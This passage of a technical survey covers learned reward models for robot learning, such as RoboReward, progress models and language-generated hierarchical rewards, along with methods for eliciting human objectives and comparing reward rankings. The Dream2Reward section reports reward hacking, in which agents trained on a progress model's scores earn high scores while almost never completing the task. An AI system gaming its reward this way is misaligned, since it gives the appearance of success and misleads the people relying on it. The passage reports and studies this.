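One experiment tested how much accuracy matters by replacing the vision-language model with a program that made a fixed share of errors while an agent learned to open a door. At 60% accuracy, the agent learned faster than with the sparse reward alone. Below 50%, it tended to do worse at first. Even when every judgement was wrong, it eventually learned the task and overtook agents without shaping, perhaps because the extra reward made it explore more. Some of the benefit of shaping may therefore not depend on the description. The small gains on opening doors and drawers, where the vision-language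 model did no better than chance, are probably of this kind.

The potential-based form removes the incentive to stay in a false positive state permanently, but errors can still waste training time. In the example, an agent in the overrated state takes an immediate loss of about 0.6 when it leaves, and it may take a long time to discover that leaving earns more reward overall. Learning was slower and less reliable in Franka Kitchen than in Meta-World.

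The protection also depends on a correct task reward, so this method needs a program that recognises success. Rocamonde and colleagues and Baumli and colleagues trained their agents without one. The person writes only a short description of the goal, but the descriptions needed some expert attention too. Müller and Kudenko corrected one to name the right burner and specified in another that the light switch was on a panel above the stove.

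## Reward models trained on robot video

Training vision-language models on robot video could make their scores accurate enough to replace the task reward. In *RoboReward* (January 2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained two models that take a video of a robot's attempt and an instruction, such as "Pull the drawer out", and return a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The models learned from about 45,000 scored examples recorded with many kinds of real robot, whereas PixL2R, an early form of this idea, was trained in simulation.

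### Making failures out of successes

Researchers usually record robot videos as examples for policies to imitate, so they favor successful attempts. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, therefore consists mostly of successes. A reward model trained only on successes could fit its training data by giving every video a 5.

Lee and colleagues made failures from these videos in two ways. In relabelling, they kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" makes the video a partial success, because the robot at least moved the pepper. With "clean the pot on the stove", the same video shows no success at all. The process has four steps:

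1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four ways for the video to fall short of an instruction, one for each score from 1 to 4.
3. A small language model writes the four instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and rejects inconsistent sets.

In clipping, the researchers kept the instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point, for example while the pepper was still in the gripper. The correct score depends on what the robot has achieved by the last frame, not on the length of the clip, as it does in PixL2R. A score of 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a score of 3 means a major requirement or several requirements are missing.

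The real failures in the training data came from RoboArena, a set of policy tests in which people wrote an instruction, watched a robot attempt it and scored its progress. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of the training examples.

### Accuracy on RoboRewardBench

To compare reward models, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench from 2,831 examples whose task descriptions did not occur in the training data. A person confirmed the score of each example. The measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

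$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If the correct scores are 5, 3 and 1 and a model gives 4, 3 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Four of the 22 models tested had larger errors than that. The table shows six of the others. The overall figure gives each source dataset equal weight.

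| Model | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward 8B from the general model Qwen3-VL 8B. Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically to understand robot scenes and estimate progress, but it ranked eleventh. All the general models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

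Errors varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages do not show. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of household tasks and 1.366 on a set of tabletop tasks with a different robot. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all models on one picking and stacking dataset, but an error of 1.491 on a dataset where the robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of two arms unfolding a towel.

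Some of the mistakes would be obvious to anyone watching. In one video, the gripper slipped to the right of a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt a 5. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the video, the description it generated had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box along. The model also gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and a 5 to one that left a toy monkey hanging above a towel instead of on it.

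The benchmark probably favours GPT-5 mini, which helped to create and check the labels. The people who confirmed the scores also saw its reasoning, which may have swayed them. GPT-5 mini was far more accurate than Qwen3-VL 8B on the Open X-Embodiment videos, but slightly less accurate on RoboArena, where the original scores came from people. RoboReward may have a similar advantage because it learned from labels that GPT-5 mini had approved. This training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.234 on the Open X-Embodiment videos but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

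An experiment with the smaller 4B model raises the same doubt about the artificial failures:

| Training data | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding only successful videos to the training data made the model worse than no training, presumably because it learned to give high scores to anything that looked like Open X-Embodiment. Adding artificial failures, made by both relabelling and clipping videos, corrected this. But much of the benchmark consists of videos relabelled and clipped by the same process, which gives a model trained on such videos an advantage. The artificial failures made almost no difference to the model's performance on RoboArena's real failures.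 They might matter more on robots for which no real failures are available, but this experiment can't show that.

### From better scores to better policies

In simulation, more accurate reward models produced better policies. Lee and colleagues took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out videos, and used each to train agents on three robot-arm tasks. The correlation between accuracy and the agents' performance was 0.83, higher than in Cao and colleagues' work on Montezuma's Revenge. However, the correlation may be weaker across unrelated models, because they can make different mistakes even when their average error is the same, while versions of a single model differ mainly in how good they are.

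They also compared three kinds of reward that a model had learned to predict from whole videos: success or failure, a continuous progress score, and a progress score with five levels. Agents learned almost as quickly from either progress score as from the simulator's own success signal, and much more slowly from the predicted success or failure. One likely reason is that a progress score can be off by a little, while a false prediction of success is completely wrong. The researchers chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

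The researchers then tested RoboReward 8B on a real robot arm. The arm's policy had already learned from demonstrations but seldom succeeded at either of two new tasks. The researchers trained it for 6,000 steps with each type of reward, then tested it in 20 trials. For one type, a person watched and gave a reward of 1 for each success.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
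| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward replaced the task reward entirely and produced most of the improvement that the person's judgements did. With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't. The tasks and settings were new to the model, but almost 4,000 of its training examples included the same type of arm.

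### One score per episode or one per step

RoboReward scores each attempt once, at the end. This matches how people judge a finished job, but it makes the reward sparse. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative of scoring progress during the attempt, so that the agent can learn which actions advanced the task and which undid earlier work.

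Scoring every step correctly is harder. When a robot has to put away several objects, the second pick may look just like the first, so the model needs a record of what has already happened. It must also run repeatedly during the attempt, and large models are often too slow for that.

*TOPReward* obtains such scores without any reward training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open models understand robot videos better than their numerical answers suggest. They therefore don't ask for a percentage. They give the model the video up to time $t$ and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then measure the probability that the model's next word is "True":

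$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Because the score is logarithmic, even small early changes in the probability noticeably affect the score. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.69, the same as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

On 497 successful videos, the rank correlation between this score and the order of the frames was 0.94. Asking the same model for percentages gave a correlation of 0.32. A counter that rose with every frame would reach 1, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the instruction affected the score. The average score was −1.68 with the correct instruction (a probability of about 0.19) and −5.04 with an instruction from another task (less than 0.01).

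Adding the usual chat formatting to the question substantially lowered the method's accuracy, which may be why it did worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro than simply asking for percentages. Chen and colleagues used the score to give more weight to the useful parts of human demonstrations, not for trial-and-error learning. This improved imitation on all six tasks. For example, a robot put a doll in a box in all ten trials, up from seven.

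### Learning from comparisons and simulated accidents

Other progress models learn from altered or failed attempts. *ReWiND* simulates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the progress score has to fall. This takes little effort, but a reversed grasp shows a gripper letting go of an object and backing away, which looks different from a gripper that misses.

Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues published in March 2026, learns to predict progress, recognise success and choose the better of two attempts. The comparisons, which resemble those used in *Motif* and RL-VLM-F, let a model learn from a failed attempt without anyone having to label how much progress each frame shows. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Robometer distinguished successful from failed attempts about as well as TOPReward but was worse at matching 20 videos to their instructions.

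In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divided each simulated robot task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbed one of these phases to make the robot fail. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper miss the object, switching off collision avoidance drives the arm into the table, and random rotations shake the object loose while the arm is carrying it. A program assigns scores that rise until the failure and then decay, or start rising again if the robot recovers. The full dataset, which includes recordings from three other sources, has 26,579 episodes.

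Their model receives the instruction, the current image and two earlier ones, and predicts both a progress score from 0 to 1 and the type of failure, if any. Its mean error was 0.081, compared with about 0.29 for the general Qwen3-VL models, 0.230 for RoboReward 8B and 0.366 for Robometer. (These errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, so RoboReward's 0.665 on its own benchmark, where scores run from 1 to 5, would be about 0.17 here.)

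The comparison overstates DenseReward's advantage. Fang and colleagues chose how fast a score should decay after a collision, and only their model had learned that convention. RoboReward had also learned to judge finished episodes, not single moments. On real recordings, DenseReward's error was 0.259, more than three times its overall error but still about half that of RoboReward 8B. The simulated failures helped, since the overall error rose from 0.081 to 0.131 when the researchers left all failures out of the training data.

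Fang and colleagues added the score to a sparse task reward. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, the agent received a progress score $r^{\text{model}}$ between 0 and 1 after every five actions:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{sim}} + \frac{5}{T_{\max}}\, r_t^{\text{model}}$$

Here $r^{\text{sim}}$ is the reward for completing the task, and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length. In an episode of 500 steps, the agent receives 100 progress scores, each multiplied by 0.01, so they add up to at most 1. If completing the task is also worth 1 and there is no discounting, an attempt that fails can never earn more than one that succeeds, however wrong the scores are. But the formula is not potential-based, so among successful attempts it can favour a slower one that collects more scores.

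Agents trained with the score added to the sparse reward did at least as well as agents trained with the sparse reward alone. On a real robot arm, adding the score raised successes from six to eight out of ten at stacking cups, and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket. Ten trials per policy are too few to be sure of either gain. The tests also don't show whether an agent could learn from the score alone, because the reward included a signal for completing the task.

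### Scores that stay high after a failure

Progress models tend to score an attempt too highly when something goes wrong late in it. If a robot carries a cup almost to the shelf and drops it, the scene can still look like the last stage of a success. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on 234 successful and 166 failed attempts by a real robot. Many of the failed attempts reached a late stage before the robot stalled or dropped something, and the progress scores often stayed high afterwards. The progress model Robo-Dopamine ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one only 41% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer.

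To measure how such errors affect agents, they also trained agents to close a microwave door in LIBERO using only Robo-Dopamine's score as the reward, and saved the policy at regular intervals. The 20% of saved policies with the highest scores succeeded in 0.5% of their test episodes. This is reward hacking, caused by the same kind of false positive that misled agents trained on image-text similarity.

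Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' own model doesn't estimate how far the task has advanced. It learns from successful videos how the scene should change over the next half second, then compares this with the actual change. Each change is a list of numbers with a direction and a size. If $a$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions and $q$ is the smaller size divided by the larger, the reward is

$$r = a\,q - 0.3\,(1-q)$$

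Moving in the right direction at the expected speed earns 1, and doing so at half that speed earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Standing still earns about −0.3, and moving the wrong way at the expected speed earns −1. A robot that has dropped the cup and stopped therefore receives a negative reward, even if it is close to the shelf.

This model ranked successes above failures 95% of the time, about as often as Robometer. But agents trained from scratch on its score alone learned to close a microwave and a drawer almost perfectly, in five runs per task. Both tasks are single movements, and the formula has an obvious drawback in longer tasks. The formula also gives a score of only 0.35 for doing the right thing twice as fast as in the demonstrations.

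Another way to counter optimism is to raise the probability required to count a video as a success. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether a video showed the robot completing its instruction, and counted a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded a threshold.

The reward model was used to select training data. A video generator predicted what the robot's cameras would show if the policy tried a task, the reward model picked out the apparent successes, and the policy learned to imitate them. Both models can overestimate success. The reward model can mistake a failure for a success, and a generator trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to show success in attempts that would fail on the robot.

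Suppose 40 of 100 generated videos show real successes. A lenient threshold might accept 36 of them along with 12 failures, so a quarter of the training videos would teach the wrong behaviour. A strict threshold might accept 24 successes and 2 failures, which would reduce that share to about 8%. Losing the other 12 good videos hardly matters when the generator can make more. A strict threshold is riskier in trial-and-error learning because it can leave the agent with almost no reward.

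A threshold also cannot correct errors that a model makes with high confidence. Guo and colleagues found their vision-language model too inaccurate without further training, so they trained it on real attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their whole system raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the generated videos. These figures do not show how much the threshold contributed.

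### One instruction and no code

For RoboReward's real-robot tasks, the description was a single sentence, "Pick up the brown monkey and move it on top of the yellow towel." Nobody had to write code, name variables, collect demonstrations of the new task or build a program to recognise success. Almost every earlier system required more than this. Experts still had to provide the robot, the learning algorithm and a policy that already succeeded sometimes.

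Someone who can't program can also provide the reward, though, by watching the robot and pressing a button after each success. This gave the best results in the experiment, but it meant watching at least 86 attempts (6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt). For a single short task, the reward model therefore mainly saves a person's time, rather than replacing an expert's knowledge. It saves more time as the number of tasks and robots grows, provided its scores remain accurate.

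Reward models trained on robot video may not remain accurate on an unfamiliar robot. Errors on RoboRewardBench varied several-fold between datasets, and a user with a new robot has no labelled videos to check the model against. RoboReward also always returns a number, even when it cannot judge the scene, for instance because the arm hides the object. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can detect such cases.

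Long tasks are another gap. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward for short tasks and leave those with several stages to future work. A model that is given only the last few images can fail to identify which stages the robot has completed, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest giving it an explicit record of the completed stages.

These scores are poor at measuring whether a robot met conditions about quality or safety. RoboReward's scoring rules concern the final state and ignore how long the robot took. If the instruction is "put the glass on the shelf without banging it" and the robot bangs the glass but doesn't break it, the final image looks perfect. Even when a violation is visible, the attempt can score 4 out of 5 if the model treats the condition as minor. GPT-5 mini also checked the training labels using one image per second, so a brief knock could fall between two images. Video doesn't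 directly show how hard a gripper squeezes, so Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose adding force and touch sensors.

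## Describing how a task should be done

The instruction "put the glass on the shelf without banging it" contains a goal and a condition on how to reach it. Most language-derived rewards cover only the goal. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward for each. A programmer writes the task reward for the goal, and a language model turns the user's description of how to do the task into an additional reward. The same task reward can serve many users, but each new preference about how to do the task requires a new additional reward.

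A description of how to do a task matters only if it changes what the agent does. Potential-based shaping does not help here because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The additional reward must therefore be able to outweigh small losses in the task reward, so a badly written reward can stop the agent from finishing the task.

### What a reward for single actions leaves out

Qian and colleagues call an ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, a flat reward. In one of their test environments, a simulated home called iTHOR, the agent carries two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between the two kinds of food.

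Suppose the agent should alternate between delivering apples and eggs. It has delivered one of each and is standing at the sink with empty hands. It should fetch an apple next if it delivered the egg last, and an egg if it delivered the apple last. The state is identical in both cases, so a flat reward for fetching an apple has to be the same whether or not that is what the user wants.

Intentions cause a similar problem. The user also wants the agent to stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool while fetching or carrying an egg, but not while dealing with an apple. When the agent walks past the stool empty-handed, the state doesn't show what it is about to fetch.

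The flat reward lacks memory, which can be added in several ways. LEARN included past actions in the state, and a reward machine tracks the current stage.

Sometimes, though, the past can be inferred from the current state. In Rescue World, a grid on which a robot delivers food and medical supplies, the user wants all supplies of one type delivered before the other. The example map in Qian and colleagues' paper starts with two of each, so if one food parcel and two medical kits remain, the robot must have delivered food first. A programmer who knows the starting numbers could then write a flat reward for fetching the other food parcel, although Qian and colleagues say that a flat reward cannot express the user's preference.

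### Two levels of decision

The agent has two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and a low-level policy chooses individual actions until that subtask ends. Each has its own reward:

$$r_H = r_{\text{task}}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o), \qquad r_L = r_{\text{sub}}(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the current subtask and $o^-$ the previous one. The programmer supplies $r_{\text{task}}$, the task reward the agent can expect to collect during the subtask, and $r_{\text{sub}}$, a reward for progress on the subtask. The language model writes $\tilde r_H$ and $\tilde r_L$. The term $\tilde r_H$ can reward alternation between subtasks because it takes the previous subtask as an input. Since $\tilde r_L$ takes the current subtask, it can apply a penalty for approaching the stool only during trips for eggs.

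To generate these terms, Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the task, the size of its rewards, parts of the environment's code, the list of subtasks and the user's text. GPT-4o wrote eight low-level reward functions. The researchers discarded any that contained errors or used unavailable quantities, trained a low-level policy with each of the others, and kept the policies that completed their subtasks. They then repeated the process for the high-level rewards and kept the agents that completed the whole task. Unlike Eureka, the method does not measure whether the behaviour matches the description until training is over.

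### Chopping in the right order

In the Kitchen environment, the agent makes a salad from a tomato, an onion and a lettuce. The task reward is 1 for a finished salad, minus 0.01 for every time step. The subtasks are chopping each of the three ingredients, combining them and putting the salad on a plate. In the text, the user asks for the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce, and tells the agent not to chop anything twice.

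The published high-level reward follows this text closely:

| Choice of subtask | Additional reward |
|---|---|
| Chop the onion straight after the tomato | 0.5 |
| Chop the lettuce straight after the onion | 0.5 |
| Chop an ingredient that is already chopped | −1 |

The right order earns a total of 1. The order onion, lettuce, tomato earns 0.5 because one of its two transitions is correct, and tomato, lettuce, onion earns nothing. The agent can't gain by repeating a rewarded pair, because chopping the same two ingredients again incurs at least 2 in penalties and earns only 0.5.

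Obeying the user makes the agent slower. Agents given only the task reward earned 0.75, which corresponds to 25 steps. Agents guided by a hand-written reward to follow the order earned about 0.70 from the task, or 30 steps. The generated reward of 1 outweighs this loss of 0.05.

A flat reward can also express this order, because the state shows which ingredients are already chopped. But the code has to use grid positions to determine what the agent is chopping. In the published example, GPT-4o's code mixes up the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so when the agent uses the counter above it, the code checks the square to its left. Wang, Tang and colleagues found this kind of misreading in generated rewards for MiniGrid.

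### Results in simulation

The researchers generated 24 candidates of each kind per environment. They measured obedience with hand-written rewards that GPT-4o had not seen. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also met the user's conditions perfectly.

| Environment | Task reward alone | With flat reward | With two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
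| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages leave out the candidates that failed earlier. Since each cell has at most 24 policies, 92.9% must be 13 out of 14, and 69.2% must be 9 out of 13. So 13 of the 24 two-level candidates in Kitchen, and 9 of the 24 in Rescue World, produced an agent that fully followed the text. A user who can tell whether the salad is finished can discard most of the failures, but in Rescue World, 4 of the 13 remaining agents would still disobey part of the text.

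The Kitchen results help explain why the two-level rewards did better. With hand-written rewards of either kind, agents followed the chopping order in every run. The flat form was therefore adequate in Kitchen, but GPT-4o had trouble writing it correctly. A newer model might close much of the gap between the two forms there. It could not fix the problem in iTHOR, where the hand-written two-level reward always produced full obedience and the hand-written flat reward never did.

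A flat reward can also lead to worse behavior than no instruction. In iTHOR, the average stool penalty was 35.2 for agents with generated flat rewards, 23.4 for agents with no instruction to avoid the stool, and 3.8 for agents with two-level rewards. Some of the two-level advantage may come from the prompts, because the researchers had already sorted the user's wishes into one text about subtasks and another about movements, while the prompt for the flat reward combined them.

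### People judged the behaviour but did not describe it

Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States for a user study through the online platform Prolific. Thirty gave usable answers, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Each participant read the conditions, watched four or six videos of agents that had completed the task, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent had kept to the conditions. Half the videos showed agents with flat rewards and half agents with two-level rewards, and the participants didn't know which was which.

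| Condition | Flat | Two-level |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type of supply at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The researchers compared each person's average ratings for the two kinds of agent using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they are mostly in the same direction. In Rescue World, the differences in the table were significant. The two kinds of agent got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones while carrying supplies, as one would expect, since the state shows whether the robot is carrying something.

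The researchers wrote the conditions, and the participants only judged whether the behaviour matched the text. The study therefore tests whether a given text produces matching behaviour, but not whether a non-expert could write a text that works. Kwon and colleagues' pilot came closer to testing this, because its users chose their own negotiating styles.

The researchers' texts are more careful than most people's would be. The Rescue World text covers the case where no supplies of the preferred type remain, and the iTHOR text gives the distance from the stool in metres. In the iTHOR prompt, Qian and colleagues also advised GPT-4o on how large the reward for alternating should be relative to the task reward, because their hand-written reward had worked only at the right scale.

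A programmer still has to supply the task reward, the subtasks and a way to recognise when each is complete. In Kitchen, the programmer also provided ready-made controllers for the subtasks and some demonstrations to start the learning. The list of subtasks limits what a user can ask for. "Chop the onion finely" would have no effect if the only subtask is "chop the onion" and the state doesn't record the size of the pieces.

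### From a description to a series of questions

People may also fail to mention things they care about. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives*, participants listed their objectives for an important decision and left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant to them. They rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a guided procedure to help non-experts identify these objectives. The user lists everything that matters about the task, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until there is no deeper reason to give. Shi and Knox call the results the fundamental objectives. For a car journey, the reason for both "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" is to save time, while the reason for "avoid tolls" is to save money.

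Asking why someone wants a task done a certain way can reveal a goal behind the preference. Someone who wants the tomato chopped before the onion may want to keep the taste of onion off the tomato, which a clean knife would do in either order. If they simply like that order, the order is itself a fundamental objective.

Each objective needs at least one measurable outcome. For example, time can be measured by the trip's duration in seconds, and money by its cost in dollars. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but braking hard to avoid a crash also produces a high peak. They recommend using several measures for an objective if an agent could exploit one of them.

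Some measures may be redundant or take a lot of effort to record, so the next step selects the sufficient set that takes the least effort. An outcome counts as covered if the set contains it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose fuel and tolls determine the cost of a trip, and recording the total takes three units of effort while recording fuel and tolls takes one each. The step then selects fuel and tolls, which take two units together. But if the user has forgotten about parking fees, the reward will omit them too.

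### Finding the weights

The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen outcomes, and the user sets the weights by answering questions about imaginary trips. If the only outcomes are time and money, the one unknown is how many dollars a minute is worth. Suppose it lies between $0 and $2.

1. Would you pay $10 to arrive 10 minutes sooner? Yes, so a minute is worth at least $1.
2. Would you pay $15? No, so it is worth at most $1.50.
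3. Would you pay $12.50? Yes, so it is worth between $1.25 and $1.50.

Taking the middle of that range gives

$$R = -(1.375 \times \text{minutes} + \text{dollars})$$

A 30-minute trip for $5 scores −46.25 and a 25-minute trip for $10 scores −44.375, so the agent would choose the faster one. Each question halves the range, which would be about six cents wide after five questions.

With more outcomes, each answer rules out part of a space with many dimensions. Shi and Knox use existing optimisation methods that need on the order of $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$ questions for $n$ outcomes, where $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Doubling the number of outcomes slightly more than doubles this figure. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't show whether a real task would take 20 questions or 200.

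The bound also assumes that every answer is correct. Suppose a minute is worth $1.40 to the user, but they answer "no" to the first question by mistake. The range becomes $0 to $1, and even if they answer every later question correctly, the estimate can only approach $1. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the procedure never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones, but this also means that the procedure can't detect the mistake.

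One paper proves that its method of selecting outcomes finds the lowest-cost sufficient set, provided the causes and costs are known, but it reports no experiments or user study. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a related method but uses simulated users, leaving open whether people can sensibly judge imaginary trajectories.

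Some evidence from studies of people supports parts of the procedure. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives helped less. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning practitioners chose better reward weights, with less mental effort, when they could see how well their reward's ranking of trajectories agreed with the intended one. These participants did not include non-experts, however, and adjusting weights by hand was still laborious.

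### Free text or guided questions

Free text is quick to write, but the user has to think of every condition and exception unprompted. Guided questions help the user think of these but take much longer to answer. They also require knowledge that many non-experts lack, such as which outcomes a sensor can measure and which outcomes cause others. Shi and Knox allow experts to supply the causal links, so the procedure may still need an expert.

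The questions do show how much the user cares about the chopping order. The Kitchen text gives the order but not how much delay it is worth, so GPT-4o had to choose the size of the bonus. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, its bonus of 1 would justify a delay of up to 100 steps. A user could settle this by answering whether they would rather have the salad in 25 steps with any chopping order or in 30 with the order they prefer.

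## How much of an objective a written description conveys

The user never gave a number for how much the chopping order mattered, so nobody could check whether GPT-4o's bonus for it was the right size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead started with objectives that already existed as formulas. They had a language model describe each one in words, then gave only the words to a model that had to write a reward function. This let them measure how much of the original objective the reward function retained.

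### Comparing two rankings

Their measure is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward function. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person:

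$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

The paper's example has four possible outcomes for a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The fourth is a risky drive that goes well nine times out of ten and otherwise ends in a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks the risky drive above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

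If a crash were scored −100, the risky drive would have an expected return of −1 and the coefficient would be 1. Both numbers fit the instruction "get there without crashing", so the instruction doesn't determine whether the car should take the risk.

A sparse reward of 1 for arriving gives the four outcomes 1, 0, 0 and 0.9. The parked car and the crash now tie. Of the other five pairs, four agree and one disagrees, so the coefficient is $(4-1)/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or 0.55.

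Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if all the trajectories start in the same state. A reward function therefore doesn't score worse just because it uses a different scale or gives the agent extra guidance of this kind.

### Six objectives put into words

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three simulations, in which the agent sets Covid-19 restrictions on a scale from 0 to 4, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or controls some of the cars on a highway. Earlier researchers had written two reward functions for each simulation, and these served as the true objectives.

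Google's Gemini 3 wrote the new reward functions. It always received a short task description and a list of the quantities it could use. In some runs it also received a realistic description of the objective, like one a careful doctor or official might write. This description included goals, outcomes to avoid and advice on trade-offs, but no weights. In other runs it received a detailed description, which another model had written after reading the true reward's code. Most of the detailed descriptions include exchange rates, for example that having another 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as imposing the strictest restrictions.

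The researchers then ranked 500 trajectories by the true reward and by the new one. The table shows the coefficient, averaged over three runs.

| Objective | What the true reward measures | Realistic description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, basic | Critical cases, strictness, changes of level | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Pandemic, political | The same, and tightening while few people are infected | under 0.4 | under 0.2 |
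| Insulin, health | Blood sugar, insulin used, death | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, cost | Price of insulin, cost of low blood sugar, death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, balanced | Speed, gaps between cars, smooth driving, collisions | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Traffic, speed | Average speed of all cars | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Without a description of the objective, Gemini's reward for "insulin, health" had a coefficient of 0.16. The two descriptions gave 0.27 and 0.21, but results varied so much between runs that neither description made a measurable difference. The descriptions did help with "insulin, cost", where the coefficient without one was at most 0.20, presumably because few people would guess that the aim is to save money. For "traffic, speed", Gemini reached 0.67 without a description, since speed is an obvious thing to reward on a highway.

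### Where the trade-offs got lost

"Traffic, speed" has only one quantity and no weights, and "the average speed of all cars" describes its formula completely. Apart from its penalty for death, "Insulin, cost" is nearly as simple, adding a price per unit of insulin to a fixed cost for every step with low blood sugar.

In "insulin, health", the penalty for a blood sugar reading $b$ (in milligrams per decilitre) and an insulin dose $u$ is

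$$10\,\big[3.5506\,\big((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2 + 10u$$

The first term is zero at the ideal reading of about 139. It is 25 at a reading of 70 but only 8.4 at 208, which is equally far from the ideal. The detailed description describes this only as a "non-linear transformation", then gives the correct weighting of the transformed reading against the dose. Readers can't use that weighting without knowing the transformation, so they couldn't work out that, under the true formula, a reading of 180 is as bad as using about a third of a unit of insulin.

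The two pandemic objectives allow a cleaner comparison because their formulas differ by a single term. Whenever the agent tightens restrictions by one level, the political version subtracts

$$10\left(\frac{\min(\rho - 0.005,\ 0)}{0.005}\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the population that is infected, critically ill or dead. If that share is 0.1%, the penalty is 6.4. Keeping the strictest restrictions in place costs 0.1 per step, so three such increases cost as much as a full lockdown for the entire episode of 192 steps. Above 0.5% there is no penalty at all.

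The detailed description gives the right weight for this term but describes the 0.5% threshold only as "negligible or very low". In a city of a million, 0.5% is 5,000 people, which many readers would not call low. A reward function with a different threshold applies one of its largest penalties at the wrong level.

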